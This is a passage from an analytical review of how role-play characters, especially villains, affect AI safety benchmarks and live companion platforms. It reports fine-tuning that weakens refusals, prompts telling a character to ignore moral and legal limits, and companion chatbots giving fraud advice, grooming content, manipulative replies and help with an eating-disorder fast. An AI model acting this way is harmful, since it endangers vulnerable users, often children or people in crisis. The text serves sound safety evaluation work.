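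Villains also can't easily explain the whole decline. Tang and colleagues, in a study described below, counted 21 villains among the same 95 roles. Suppose all 21 refused as rarely as Freddy Krueger. The other 74 would then need to average about 89% to produce the overall figure (a rough calculation that is not in the paper):

(95 × 74.78 − 21 × 23.5) / 74 ≈ 89.3

That is still nine points below the original model. Most villains probably refused more often than Freddy, which would put the other roles even lower. The training itself therefore seems to weaken refusals, perhaps because RoleBench's creators deleted every refusal from the data.

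The effect also depends on the model and the training method. Full training changes all of a model's weights, while LoRA trains only a small number of added weights. The table shows average refusal rates on AdvBench for the ten roles.

| Model | Before training | After full training | After LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 98.5% | 76.4% | 87.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.0% | 88.2% | 89.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99.4% | 93.1% | 85.0% |

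LoRA damaged LLaMA's safety much less than full training did, but it damaged Gemma's more. The same ten characters can therefore look quite dangerous or fairly safe, depending on which model plays them and how its developers trained it.

Refusal rates can also mislead. In one of the paper's examples, from a different question set, a user asks what would happen if he gave his mother bleach to drink. The original model explained that bleach can kill and advised contacting emergency services. The version trained to play Gaston laughed and boasted about his own drinking. Neither answer is a refusal, but only the first is safe. This problem should be smaller on AdvBench, where the prompts are more direct requests for harmful help.

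The proposed remedy, SaRFT, identifies training examples that could make the model less safe. It compares how likely each answer is under a prompt that only describes the character and under one that also tells the model to ignore moral and legal limits. If the second prompt makes the answer more likely, SaRFT keeps the model close to its original behaviour on that example. With LLaMA, this raised the average refusal rate from 76.4% to 92.5% and left the role-play score almost unchanged. The researchers tested SaRFT on only the ten roles, all of them media characters or real people, so it may work less well for the other 85 or for original characters.

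### When the request suits the villain

In *The Rise of Darkness*, Tang and colleagues argue that villains and risky requests compound each other's risk, an effect they call risk coupling. To measure how closely a request fits a villain, they had GPT-4 write typical provocative questions for each villain, then calculated how similar in meaning the request was to those questions.

Their main experiment varied the share of villains in the training data but not the riskiness of the requests. In each run, they trained LLaMA-3-8B on 25,458 RoleBench examples, of which 0% to 50% came from villains. As the villains' share rose, the model got worse at questions about offensive language and social bias, and better at tests of role knowledge and style.

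Tang and colleagues chose the villains for their potential to produce biased or harmful content, which partly builds the link between villains and harm into the experiment. The safety scores come from SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test that measures whether the model can recognise an offensive remark, not whether it makes one while playing Hannibal Lecter.

The paper doesn't report the comparison needed to show that the two risks compound, which would cover heroes and villains, each with both ordinary and risky requests. Suppose the unsafe-answer rate is 1% for heroes with ordinary requests, 5% for heroes with risky ones, and 3% for villains with ordinary ones. If the two effects added up, the rate for villains with risky requests would be 7%. A rate of 20% would be good evidence of compounding.

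It does offer some indirect support. Tang and colleagues selected 4,886 examples closely tied to the villains' stories, generated new answers to them, and trained the model further on the safer ones. The average safety score rose from 0.594 to 0.649 with LLaMA-3-8B and from 0.680 to 0.722 with a larger Mistral model. Such examples are evidently useful for safety training, but these gains don't show how much more dangerous the combination is than either part alone.

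If risk coupling is real, the choice of characters can't be separated from the choice of requests. For example, adding ten characters who are poisoners to a benchmark might barely change its safety scores if every request is about computer hacking.

### Why prompted models play villains badly

Yi and colleagues tested 18 models that had no extra role-play training. On their benchmark, Moral RolePlay, which has 200 characters at each of four moral levels, average fidelity fell with every step down:

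| Moral level | Description | Average fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Moral paragons | Virtuous and selfless | 3.21 |
| 2. Flawed but good | Well-meaning, with faults or questionable methods | 3.14 |
| 3. Egoists | Selfish and manipulative, but not necessarily malicious | 2.71 |
| 4. Villains | Actively seek to harm others or cause chaos | 2.62 |

The biggest drop, 0.43 points, is between flawed heroes and egoists. The further drop from egoists to villains is only 0.09. The models therefore seem to have trouble with selfish characters in general, including those who never try to hurt anyone.

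Some details support Yi and colleagues' view that safety training is to blame. Among villains, the traits with the largest average deductions were hypocritical (3.55), deceitful (3.54) and selfish (3.52). The models also tended to replace scheming with open aggression. In one scene, two cunning monarchs were supposed to manipulate each other, but Claude Opus 4.1 had them shout insults and threats.

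Other details fit the safety-training explanation less well. In the fuller trait tables from an earlier version of the paper, loyal moral paragons lost more points on average (3.43) than cruel villains (3.33), and there is no obvious reason why safety training would discourage loyalty. Yi and colleagues also point to the low villain scores of Claude models, which are known for strong safety training. But they didn't measure how much safety training each model had received, and Qwen3-Max had the lowest score. The claim that models portray villains worse is well supported, but the cause is less certain. Jun and colleagues found that the moral gap widened after preference training, which suggests that safety training is at least part of the cause.

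### Why the studies do not conflict

It may seem odd that playing a villain makes one model dangerous and another unconvincing. But the studies changed the models in different ways and then measured different things:

| Study | How the model became a villain | What the researchers measured | Result for villains |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beware of Your Po!* | Training on one role's dialogue | Refusals of harmful requests | Fewer refusals |
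| *The Rise of Darkness* | Training on a mix of roles | Multiple-choice safety questions | Lower safety, better role-play |
| Moral RolePlay | A prompt with a profile and a scene | Fidelity to the character | Poorer acting |

Training a model on a villain's lines can weaken the habits it learned in safety training. Prompting it to play the villain leaves those habits in place, and they can interfere with the performance. Both results are consistent with a conflict between safety training and the role, in which enough further training overrides the safety training but a prompt alone often does not.

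None of these studies measures how often a model prompted to play a villain gives unsafe answers to harmful requests, although many benchmarks test this. *Beware of Your Po!* ran a similar test with a prompt that combined a role's profile with instructions to ignore moral and legal limits. Refusals on BeaverTails, another set of harmful questions, fell from 91.4% to 63.3%. The paper doesn't report a rate for the profile alone, so the instructions could have caused most or all of the drop.

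A benchmark with too many villains can therefore make a model look both more harmful and worse at acting. Suppose a designer replaces a tenth of the characters, all heroes, with villains. Based on Moral RolePlay's averages, the fidelity score would fall by about 0.06 points (0.1 × 0.59). If the heroes refused as often as Queen Catherine's model and the villains as rarely as Freddy Krueger's, the refusal rate would fall by about seven percentage points (0.1 × 70.5). This is an extreme case, but it shows that a modest change in the characters could affect a safety score far more than an acting score.

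Designers also need to define "villain", because two benchmarks could each report that 20% of their characters are villains and still have quite different characters. For example, *Beware of Your Po!* puts Deadpool in its negative group. Tang and colleagues picked 21 villains from the same list and did not include him, but they did include Jackie Moon, who owns a basketball team in a comedy.

### Gender, ethnicity and occupation

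There is much less evidence about other stereotypes. Occhipinti and colleagues warn that film dialogue may bring stereotyped roles and biases into their data, but they didn't measure the effect.

**Gender.** Of the 21 villains in *The Rise of Darkness*, 19 are male, one is a woman (the witch Mary Sibley) and one is the computer HAL 9000. Only nine of RoleBench's 95 English roles are women, so the benchmark can't show whether female villains produce different safety results from male ones.

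Both studies also class Dr. Frank-N-Furter, from *The Rocky Horror Picture Show*, as a villain or a negative character. *Beware of Your Po!* describes him as a flamboyant transgender scientist who represents rebellion and freedom. The negative label is defensible because he kills someone in the film. But if a benchmark's only transgender character is a murderer, its results can't separate the effects of gender identity and villainy.

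**Ethnicity.** The evidence is mostly about prejudice in a model's answers, not about the ethnicity of the character it plays. Tang and colleagues saw scores fall on a set of bias questions that includes questions about race. They also cite *Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023), in which Deshpande and colleagues found that ChatGPT's toxicity varied greatly with the persona it played, and that ChatGPT targeted some races more than others whatever the persona. Neither result shows whether a model is less safe when it plays, for example, a Black character instead of a white one with the same personality.

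A character's job can give it a reason to refuse. *Beware of Your Po!* gives an example in which a user asks a model playing Stephen Hawking how to make bullets for a 3D-printed gun. One trained version replied that, as a physicist, he knew nothing about firearms, while another gave basic instructions. A gunsmith couldn't use the physicist's excuse, so a benchmark full of soldiers and criminals might draw out more harmful detail than one full of teachers. This is only one example, and a proper test would change only the character's job.

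Films can also misrepresent a profession. The psychiatrist in RoleBench is Hannibal Lecter, a serial killer, so his answers are a poor guide to those of the "Psychologist" on Character.AI.

### Exaggerated speech

The best evidence about exaggerated speech comes from the training examples that SaRFT flagged as harmful, which made up 41% of Gaston's data and 20% of Stephen Hawking's. The researchers read a selection and found that Gaston's flagged answers were more abrasive and exaggerated than his other answers, while Hawking's showed fewer signs of his personality.

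This does not prove that exaggeration makes a model unsafe. The prompt that SaRFT uses to find harmful examples includes an instruction for the character to be "disrespectful", so it would tend to flag rude answers even if they weren't dangerous. A better test would be to rewrite Gaston's lines in plain language without changing their meaning, then train a second model on them.

In the paper's opening example, the trained model used the playful tone of Po, the cheerful hero of *Kung Fu Panda*, to justify a harmful answer. This suggests that an exaggerated manner could weaken safeguards even when the character isn't a villain, although the paper gives no refusal rate for Po.

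Prompts can also exaggerate a personality. The role-play prompt in *Beware of Your Po!*, which comes from RoleBench's creators, tells every character not to be too formal or polite. A model may also repeat the profile's wording. When Occhipinti and colleagues prompted Llama 3.1 8B with short biographies, unusual words from the biographies reappeared at a rate of 40.7%, compared with 5.8% in the original film dialogue. A profile that calls someone "sadistic" and "vain" may produce a character who keeps saying so. After training on film dialogue, the model's rate fell to 5.2%. Training can therefore make speech more natural, even if it also makes the model less safe.

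### Bullies and jealous partners

Film characters cover some of the character types common on Character.AI. The ten roles in *Beware of Your Po!* include Gaston, a possessive suitor who tries to force Belle to marry him, and Stifler, from *American Pie*, who torments a classmate.

The study's requests to these characters are about things like weapons and poison, but a jealous boyfriend character is more likely to do harm by demanding that the user stop seeing her friends. A benchmark could therefore include the right type of character and still miss the main risk.

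Many of the harsh characters on platforms also fall between hero and villain. The cold chief executive and the school bully are selfish or unkind, but they don't usually want to destroy anyone. They probably belong with Moral RolePlay's egoists, and a benchmark with only clear heroes and villains would leave them out.

*CompanionSafe* comes closer to testing the jealous partner. Liao and colleagues found that even the safest models remained vulnerable to control, manipulation, infidelity and disregard for the user. The study included no villains for comparison, so it shows that ordinary companions can become controlling under pressure but not whether a jealous profile makes this more likely.

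Among seven-turn conversations that became unsafe, only 16% did so in the companion's first reply, and 44% did so after the third. A benchmark with only one question per character would miss most of these failures.

These results are compatible with Moral RolePlay, in which models were bad at playing manipulative characters, because the standards are very different. A convincing schemer has to stay subtle and consistent for a whole scene, whereas a companion fails the safety test if it makes one clearly manipulative remark, such as one that makes a lonely user feel guilty for logging off.

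Safety classifiers can miss this kind of harm. Liao and colleagues trained CompanionGuard on failures from their benchmark. It scored 68.3 out of 100 on macro-F1, a measure that combines missed harms and false alarms. The general-purpose classifier gpt-oss-safeguard-20B scored 37.4, even with the same safety policy. CompanionGuard had an advantage because it was trained on similar conversations. Still, a benchmark that relies on a general-purpose classifier may overlook a partner's controlling behavior even if it catches a villain's threats.

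### How current the evidence is

The strongest evidence that villains reduce safety comes from old, small models. *Beware of Your Po!* tested three models from 2024, none larger than 9 billion parameters. *The Rise of Darkness* trained LLaMA-3-8B and a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, both from 2024. It also compared existing models, some as old as GPT-3.5 Turbo and LLaMA 2.

Moral RolePlay appeared at a conference in July 2026, but the 18 models tested on it, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, are from 2025 or earlier. Yi and colleagues tested only literary characters, mainly in English, and warn that the results may not apply to games or other interactive media. The five open-weight models that Jun and colleagues tested in 2026 showed the same weakness with immoral characters.

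*CompanionSafe*, from October 2026, tests the newest models, only some of which did much better than older ones. Averaged over the four conversation lengths, GPT-4o mini, from 2024, was unsafe in 36.5% of conversations, compared with 3.8% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40.6% for Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite, both from 2026. Freddy Krueger's 23.5% refusal rate may therefore poorly predict how the safest current models would behave in the same role. If a newer model rarely gives unsafe answers in any role, having too many villains will also distort its average less. But a model with a low average could still have much higher rates in a few roles, and these studies don't show how large the gap between villains and other characters is in the newest models.

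One role in *RoleFUZZER* (2026) is a game villain who must stay threatening and contemptuous without making threats that mirror real-world hatred of particular groups. If the player shows real distress or says the safeword, "lantern", the villain must de-escalate at once. The model fails if it turns into a helpful assistant during ordinary play or ignores either signal. A benchmark built this way could distinguish a frightening performance from a harmful one, which a refusal rate can't do.

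## What safety tests on live platforms show

Researchers choose the model, the profile and the settings in a laboratory test, whereas on a live platform the company chooses the model and the filters, and users write most of the characters. Several teams tested live platforms in 2025 and 2026, and their results support the laboratory finding that villains are less safe. The results also suggest that the platform affects safety more than its mix of characters does.

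### How the largest test worked

Wei and colleagues tested 16 character platforms. Character.AI and JanitorAI each had more than 100 million visits a month, while Botify AI, the smallest, had about 500,000.

The researchers tested 100 popular and 100 random characters on each platform. Their 5,000 questions came from SALAD-Bench, an existing safety benchmark, and covered 16 kinds of harm, such as fraud, defamation and dangerous information. They divided the questions at random among the popular characters, 50 each, then shuffled the questions and did the same with the random characters. Each set of 100 characters answered every question once, for a total of about 160,000 answers across all the platforms.

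The researchers asked each question in a new chat so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones. They sent it twice in a row because some platforms cut long answers short and some characters open with a fixed line whatever the user types. An automated judge, MD-Judge, then rated the two replies together.

To check the judge, the researchers labeled 500 answers themselves. MD-Judge agreed with them on 85%. About 85% of the answers it marked as unsafe really were unsafe by their labels, and it caught 88% of the unsafe ones. Errors of this kind nearly cancel out in an average. If they were the same everywhere, human labels would lower the platforms' overall rate of 65.1% only slightly (this reference's own calculation):

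65.1 × 0.853 / 0.884 ≈ 62.8

The errors could matter more in comparisons between types of character. The paper doesn't report whether MD-Judge is equally accurate for villains and friends, and MD-Judge might wrongly flag a villain's empty threats as dangerous.

### Platforms compared with ordinary models

The platforms gave unsafe answers to 65.1% of the questions on average, compared with 17.7% for ten general-purpose models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. LoveScape had the lowest unsafe rate of the platforms, at just under 39%, and Joyland had the highest, at about 80%. All ten general-purpose models were below 25%.

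The gap of 47 points does not measure the effect of role-play alone. The platforms used characters and the general-purpose models did not, but many platforms also had different models, extra training for role-play, hidden instructions and weaker filters. Any of these could account for much of the gap. Wei and colleagues say they tested the general-purpose models by the same method, but not whether this included sending each question twice, which gives a model a second chance to give an unsafe answer. Isolating the effect of role-play would require giving the same model the same questions with and without a character.

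The average of 65.1% also gives every platform equal weight, so it describes a typical platform better than a typical visit. According to the paper's visitor numbers, Character.AI and JanitorAI together receive more than 60% of all visits to the 16 sites but make up only an eighth of the average.

Few of the platforms' safe answers were refusals. Wei and colleagues put the share at under 12% in their conference slides, presumably as an average, since JanitorAI reached 28%. Among the general-purpose models, Phi-4 had the highest share, at 40%, while two Llama models were below 10%. These percentages are shares of safe answers only, whereas a refusal rate usually covers all answers. The researchers also detected refusals by looking for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I can't", so they could have counted a character's ordinary apologies as refusals.

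### Popular characters were less safe

Popular characters gave more unsafe answers than randomly chosen ones on 13 of the 16 platforms. The difference was statistically significant on eight of them and reached about 10 percentage points. If popularity made no difference, popular characters would give more unsafe answers on 13 or more platforms only about 1% of the time.

One possible reason is that popular characters are more often violent or domineering, as they are on Character.AI. Wei and colleagues suggest that strict safety measures might make characters less appealing, which would give platforms a reason to avoid such measures. The study's results are consistent with both explanations.

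Some platforms label certain characters as suitable for adult content. These characters were less safe than the others on every platform that had both kinds, and the difference was significant on five, even though the researchers didn't count adult content itself as unsafe. A benchmark that leaves out such characters, as most sets of film and book characters probably do, could therefore make these platforms look safer than they are, even on topics unrelated to adult content.

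### Do characters differ by more than chance?

With only 50 questions each, characters would get different scores even if the platform treated them all identically. On a platform with an average unsafe-answer rate of 65%, the standard deviation from luck alone would be

√(0.65 × 0.35 / 50) ≈ 0.067

or 6.7 percentage points. About 95% of identical characters would score between 52% and 78%.

Wei and colleagues tested whether the real scores were more spread out than this. They used a chi-square test, which sorts the characters into score ranges and compares the number in each range with the number expected by chance:

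χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

Here O is the observed number of characters in a range and E is the number expected by chance. For example, chance would put roughly five of a platform's 200 characters above 78%. If 25 scored that high, this range alone would add 80 to the total, far more than chance could plausibly explain.

The scores did not fit the chance pattern on any of the 16 platforms (p < 0.001 for each). To check the method, the researchers split the answers of general-purpose models into 100 lists of 50, as if 100 identical characters had given them. The scores for these lists followed the chance pattern, so the random lists of questions did not cause the extra spread on the platforms.

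The choice of character therefore does affect the score, although the test doesn't measure by how much. Individual scores are still unreliable, because a character that scores 70% on 50 questions could easily have a true rate of 60% or 80%. The middle of a ranking of individual characters would be mostly noise.

### Which characters were less safe

To find out what the less safe characters had in common, Wei and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash label each character's job, personality, relationship with the user and other features. When they checked 100 characters by hand, they agreed with the labels in 96% of cases. They then subtracted each platform's average score from its characters' scores, so that a villain wouldn't look worse just because its platform was lax.

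| Feature | Type of character | Difference from platform average (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Job or role | Villain, criminal, sex worker or adult content creator | More than +15 |
| Personality | Cruel, vain or corrupt | About +13 |
| Relationship | Enemy | +8.2 |
| Relationship | Lover or paramour | +7.2 |
| Attitude | Dislikes the user | +5.0 |
| Attitude | Likes the user | −1.9 |
| Relationship | Friend | −4.2 |
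| Relationship | Acquaintance | −4.7 |
| Age | Child | −9.7 |
| Personality | Humble, optimistic or diplomatic | About −10 |

The character's race and sex made almost no difference to how safe the answers were overall. This is some of the only evidence on race from real platforms, but it doesn't show whether the answers treated any group unfairly.

These differences can't be added together. A villain is usually also cruel and often an enemy, so a cruel enemy villain would not necessarily score 36 points above average. Some gaps may also have other causes. For example, sex workers are likely to be adult characters, and child characters can't be, which probably explains part of the gap between their scores. The paper doesn't report the effect of each feature with the others held constant.

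The researchers also trained a program to use these features to identify the less safe characters. It achieved an F1-score of 0.81, where 1 is perfect. But they left out every character that scored between the average and one standard deviation above it, which would have been the hardest to classify.

Some of the villains' extra unsafe answers may be insults and threats, which a user who chose a villain might expect. Wei and colleagues are more worried that characters who were criminals or sex workers also gave real advice on fraud and other crimes. They argue that some characters are supposed to be unsafe in certain ways, and that users should be able to see how unsafe each character is before choosing one.

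Their slides illustrate the problem with a character called Asuka, whose name and manner match the short-tempered pilot in the anime *Neon Genesis Evangelion*. When a user tells her that they feel suicidal, a standard refusal would be out of character. A fan of the series would find a cruel reply most in character, but it could put the user in danger.

### The platform matters more than the mix

The 41-point gap between LoveScape and Joyland is much larger than most gaps between types of character. Even the gap between cruel and humble characters is only about 23 points. If a benchmark designer replaced a tenth of a platform's characters with villains, and the characters removed were average, the platform's unsafe-answer rate would rise by only about 1.5 points, a tenth of the 15-point gap between villains and average characters.

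The platforms also have different characters, which could explain part of the 41-point difference but is unlikely to explain most of it. The table suggests that a platform with only villains would differ from one with only humble characters by about 25 points, and no real platform is close to either extreme. Characters that combine several bad traits could differ by more, but the rest of the difference probably comes from the model, its training and the platform's filters.

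A skewed set of characters is a smaller problem when comparing the safety of Joyland and LoveScape than when estimating an exact rate for either. But if two platforms differ by only three or four points, a different mix of characters could reverse their ranking.

### Weak points in the design

Wei and colleagues used the "attack enhanced" part of SALAD-Bench, whose creators had modified the questions to make models more likely to fail. Wei and colleagues added no tricks of their own and argue that a single direct question is close to how people normally use these sites. That is doubtful, since few people who open a chat with "Mafia Husband" want instructions for financial fraud. The 65.1% rate measures how platforms respond to difficult harmful requests and is weak evidence of how often ordinary conversations go wrong.

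Single questions also miss harm that builds up over a conversation, and Wei and colleagues name longer tests as the next step.

The "random" characters came from the default listing that visitors see on arrival. Platforms have a reason to show appealing characters there, so these were probably more popular than a truly random sample. If so, the study underestimates the gap between popular and obscure characters.

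The popular set has smaller problems. Character.AI and Dopple.ai don't rank characters by popularity, so the researchers used each site's own list of popular characters. For Talkie, they collected more than 10,000 characters and kept the 100 with the most messages. They also picked roughly equal numbers from the male and female listings, regardless of the real proportions. This probably did not distort the results, since gender had little connection with safety.

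### Separating media and original characters

The paper doesn't report separate results for media and original characters, although the platforms have plenty of both. Benchmark designers need this comparison more than any other, and the existing data could probably provide it.

Wei and colleagues released the questions, the answers and the characters' metadata, which they describe as including descriptions, opening scenarios and, on all but one platform, tags. They did not label whether a character comes from a published work. But a language model could add that label from the character's name and description, as Kieserman and colleagues' model did for Character.AI, and people could check a sample. The paper also includes the prompts for labeling personality and relationships, so other researchers could compare media villains with original villains.

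The sample is large enough. Suppose half of the 3,200 characters are media characters and that scores within a platform have a standard deviation of 15 points. The standard error of the difference would be

15 × √(1/1,600 + 1/1,600) ≈ 0.53

which gives a margin of about one point either way. The comparison could therefore detect even a small effect, though it would be less precise for villains alone.

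Comparing characters from popular media with those users invent would not isolate the effect of fame. Fans may write longer profiles for Sukuna than other users write for a school bully, and the researchers could not see most of the full character definitions. A clear difference between the two groups would still be a reason not to use one to represent the other, whatever its cause.

### Two neutral partners

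*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* takes nearly the opposite approach, with very few characters and long conversations. The researchers simulated nine users with conditions such as depression or an eating disorder, or with the hostile views of the incel movement. Each simulated user spent 40 exchanges getting to know the companion, then raised risky subjects, such as skipping meals or drinking to cope with flashbacks, in conversations of up to 15 turns.

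On Replika, each simulated user had a companion in boyfriend or girlfriend mode. On Character.AI, the researchers used only two neutral characters, "Boyfriend" and "Arranged Girlfriend", and left out openly toxic ones.

GPT-5 judged 15.2% of Replika's 1,674 responses harmful, compared with 35.7% of Character.AI's 1,586. It agreed with human labels on 87% of a sample of Replika responses. Leaving out the toxic characters evidently didn't make Character.AI look safe. But the study tested only two characters, so it can't show whether the difference comes from the platform or from how the characters' creators wrote them.

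Most of the harm came from sympathetic replies. When a simulated user announced a dangerous plan, supportive replies were harmful 72% of the time on Replika and 60% on Character.AI. In one conversation, a user with an eating disorder planned to eat nothing the next day, and Replika promised to help her stick to the plan.

The rate of harmful responses depended heavily on the subject of the conversation. On Replika, 62.5% of responses were harmful when users with an eating disorder talked about making up for what they had eaten, compared with none when anxious users talked about their worries. The companion was much the same each time, so the difference came mainly from the user and the topic. A benchmark with a perfect sample of characters could therefore still give a misleading rate if it tested them in the wrong situations.

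### Other ways of choosing characters

In MIRROR-Eval, the test with simulated users in suicidal crisis, Liao and colleagues chose a best friend, a bully and a therapist to cover a wide range of Character.AI's characters. All three ran on the same model, so differences between them should come mainly from their profiles.

Those differences were small, with at least five harmful behaviours in 85.0% to 92.5% of the 20-turn conversations, a range of 7.5 points across the characters. On the same test, the figure was 76.7% for Replika, 82.5% for Grok 4.3, 35.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 16.7% for GPT-5.5 and 10.0% for Claude Sonnet 5. The general-purpose models were therefore more than 70 points apart without playing any character. Grok's result shows that a system can score as badly as a companion app without role-play.

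Which character behaved more harmfully depended on the user's situation. When users had suicidal thoughts but no plan, the therapist averaged more harmful behaviours per conversation than the best friend (12.2 against 10.6). When users had a plan, the best friend averaged more (21.2 against 17.9). Applying the ranking from one stage of the crisis to the other would therefore have been wrong.

For *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025), a report by the campaign group ParentsTogether Action, adult researchers set up Character.AI accounts for five fictional children aged 12 to 15. They then searched for ten characters that would appeal to each child, choosing only those with at least 5,000 previous interactions. The 50 they chose included celebrities, fictional characters and generic types.

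The researchers chatted with each character for 15 minutes and selected the 26 that offered ideas, asked questions and kept the conversation going. They then talked to those characters for another 30 to 60 minutes. In about 50 hours, they recorded 669 harmful responses, or one every four and a half minutes on average. The largest group, 296, involved grooming or sexual exploitation.

Unlike a random sample, this selection reflects what a particular child might look for. But dropping the 24 duller characters probably raised the count of unsafe answers, and the researchers sometimes introduced sensitive topics themselves. They also didn't report the total number of responses, so there is no rate to compare with other studies. Character.AI has since ended open-ended chats for minors, so nobody can repeat the test under the same conditions.

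Chatbots playing heroes and gentle characters from popular media can cause harm. One playing Rey, the heroine of recent *Star Wars* films, told a simulated 13-year-old girl how to hide from her parents that she wasn't taking her antidepressants. Another, playing Eeyore, the donkey from *Winnie-the-Pooh*, persuaded the same girl that the only two guests at her birthday party had come to mock her. A benchmark that treats film heroes as the safe comparison group could miss such cases.

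For *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) took the top 500 characters from a directory of popular Character.AI characters and rebuilt them on their own site. For a week, 102 adults talked to whichever characters they preferred, producing 17,305 exchanges. Because participants chose the characters themselves, popular characters should count for more in the results, as they do on a real platform.

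The rebuilt characters only approximated the originals, because Deng and colleagues had GPT-5 write the backstories and typical scenes and GPT-4.1 play the characters. The study can therefore show how people use a realistic selection of characters, but not how safe Character.AI is.

The four tests of live platforms all produced high numbers, but each number counts something different:

| Test | Characters | What it counts | Result |
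|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | 200 on each of 16 platforms | Unsafe answers to single hard questions | 65.1% |
| *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation* | Two neutral Character.AI partners, plus Replika companions | Harmful responses to vulnerable users | 35.7% on Character.AI, 15.2% on Replika |
| Liao and colleagues | Three contrasting Character.AI types, plus Replika | Conversations with at least five harmful behaviours | 85.0% to 92.5% on Character.AI, 76.7% on Replika |
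| ParentsTogether Action | 50 that might appeal to particular children | Harmful responses in about 50 hours | 669 |

Both studies that include Replika found it less harmful than Character.AI. The absolute rates can't be compared across rows, so the table doesn't show, for example, that neutral partners are safer than the characters in Wei and colleagues' sample.

### Comparing platforms with the laboratory

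The link between villains and unsafe answers looks much weaker on live platforms than in the laboratory. In the laboratory tests in *Beware of Your Po!*, the model trained as Queen Catherine refused about 70 percentage points more often than the one trained as Freddy Krueger. On live platforms, villains were a little over 15 points less safe than average.

The gap between villains and other characters is probably smaller on platforms than in the laboratory for several reasons. The laboratory figure compares two extreme roles, while the platform figure averages many villains. The laboratory researchers also trained a separate model for each role, whereas a platform usually has one or a few models playing everyone. Because the average rate on platforms is already 65%, villains can't be more than 35 points worse. The laboratory result is good evidence that training on a villain's dialogue can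 be dangerous, but a designer shouldn't expect a gap of that size between characters on a real site.

The results for friendly characters depend on the type of test. On the platforms that Wei and colleagues tested, friends were about 12 points safer than enemies, but in MIRROR-Eval the best friend was almost as harmful as the bully. A friendly character has little reason to explain how to commit fraud, but it tends strongly to agree with the user, which is dangerous when the user is planning to hurt themselves. The neutral partners on Character.AI failed in the same way. A benchmark of explicit harmful requests will therefore tend to rank villains as the main risk, while a benchmark of emotional crises may not.

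Laboratory tests also suggest that the model matters more than the character. In *CompanionSafe*, ten models played the same 1,300 original characters, so the characters can't explain the differences between models. Average unsafe rates ranged from 3.8% to 43.2%, and still ranged from 1.2% to 23.2% when the companion spoke only once.

The platforms' rate of 65.1% is far above the average for any model in *CompanionSafe*, but the questions, judges and models were all different, so this gap is not enough to conclude that platforms are much less safe than laboratory tests suggest. For a fairer comparison, researchers could write full character profiles themselves, publish them on a platform, give the same profiles to an ordinary model, and ask both the same questions. Any remaining gap would come from the platform's model, instructions and filters. Using both media and original characters would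 also show whether fame has the same effect on the platform as on the ordinary model.

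## How to calculate the error from an unrepresentative sample

Even with the same model, requests and judge, a benchmark's unsafe-answer rate can differ from a platform's because the mix of characters is different or because characters of the same type behave differently. Reweighting corrects only for the mix, and it sometimes makes the total error larger.

### Separating the mix from the behaviour

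To separate the two effects, a designer sorts the characters into groups, such as antagonists, neutral characters and friends. Then:

platform rate − benchmark rate = effect of a different mix + effect of different behaviour within groups

In symbols, the right-hand side is

Σ (p − s) × b + Σ p × (q − b)

Here p is a group's share of the platform and s is its share of the benchmark. The group's unsafe-answer rate is q on the platform and b in the benchmark, and Σ sums over all groups. The equation always holds because p × b is added once and subtracted once.

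Demographers have long used this method to compare death rates. One country may have a higher death rate than another because its people are older, or because more of them die at each age. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* extends the method to any number of factors, so a benchmark designer could separate the effect of a character's archetype from the effect of the character's relationship with the user.

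According to the manual, a trait can strongly predict an outcome without explaining a difference between two populations. For example, race may predict who is poor, but a change in the racial mix may explain little of the change in poverty between two years. Similarly, villains can be much less safe than other characters and still cause little error if the benchmark has nearly the right share of them.

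The split depends on how the designer defines the groups. If the benchmark's antagonists are film murderers and the platform's are school bullies, the difference between them counts as behaviour. If murderers and bullies are separate groups, it counts as mix, which reweighting can correct only if the benchmark has some bullies. Narrower groups also contain fewer characters, which makes each group's rate less certain.

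### An example where reweighting makes the error larger

The numbers in this example are invented.

| Group | Benchmark share (s) | Benchmark unsafe rate (b) | Platform share (p) | Platform unsafe rate (q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antagonists | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.66 |
| Neutral characters | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Friends | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.26 |

The benchmark's plain average is

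0.40 × 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.40

The benchmark has far too many antagonists, so the designer reweights the result with the platform's shares:

0.15 × 0.60 + 0.45 × 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.305

But the platform's true rate is

0.15 × 0.66 + 0.45 × 0.38 + 0.40 × 0.26 = 0.374

The plain average was 2.6 percentage points too high, and the reweighted one is 6.9 points too low. The formula explains why:

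- **Mix:** (−0.25 × 0.60) + (0.05 × 0.30) + (0.20 × 0.20) = −0.095
- **Behaviour:** (0.15 × 0.06) + (0.45 × 0.08) + (0.40 × 0.06) = +0.069

The benchmark had too many antagonists, which made its rate too high, but its characters within each group behaved more safely, which made the rate too low. These errors mostly cancelled out. Reweighting removed the error from the extra antagonists but left the other unchanged.

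If both effects point in the same direction, reweighting always brings the estimate closer to the truth. If they point in opposite directions, it helps only when the mix effect is more than twice the behaviour effect. Here the mix effect was 9.5 points, below the 13.8-point threshold, so reweighting made the estimate less accurate.

A designer usually knows every column of the table except the last, so they can't tell which case applies. The reweighted figure is still useful if the designer describes it correctly, as the rate the benchmark's characters would produce if they were mixed in the platform's proportions. The designer can treat it as an estimate of the platform's rate only with evidence that the benchmark's characters and the platform's characters behave alike.

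Reweighting also makes the average somewhat less precise, because a few characters count for a lot. In this example, each friend counts double and each antagonist counts for less than half. If scores vary equally within each group, the reweighted average of 100 characters is about as precise as the average of 73 characters sampled in the right proportions.

### When the benchmark has no original characters

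To reweight by origin, the designer weights media and original characters by their share of the platform. This requires a value of b for each group, so the designer can't do it with a benchmark that has only media characters.

Using other weights doesn't solve this. Any weighted average of the three benchmark rates falls between 0.20 and 0.60, so some weights would produce 0.374 by luck, but the benchmark's data doesn't show which ones.

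The data can only set limits. About 67% of public characters on Character.AI come from a fandom, by the estimate given earlier. If fandom characters have the reweighted rate of 0.305, and x is the unknown rate for original characters, the overall rate is

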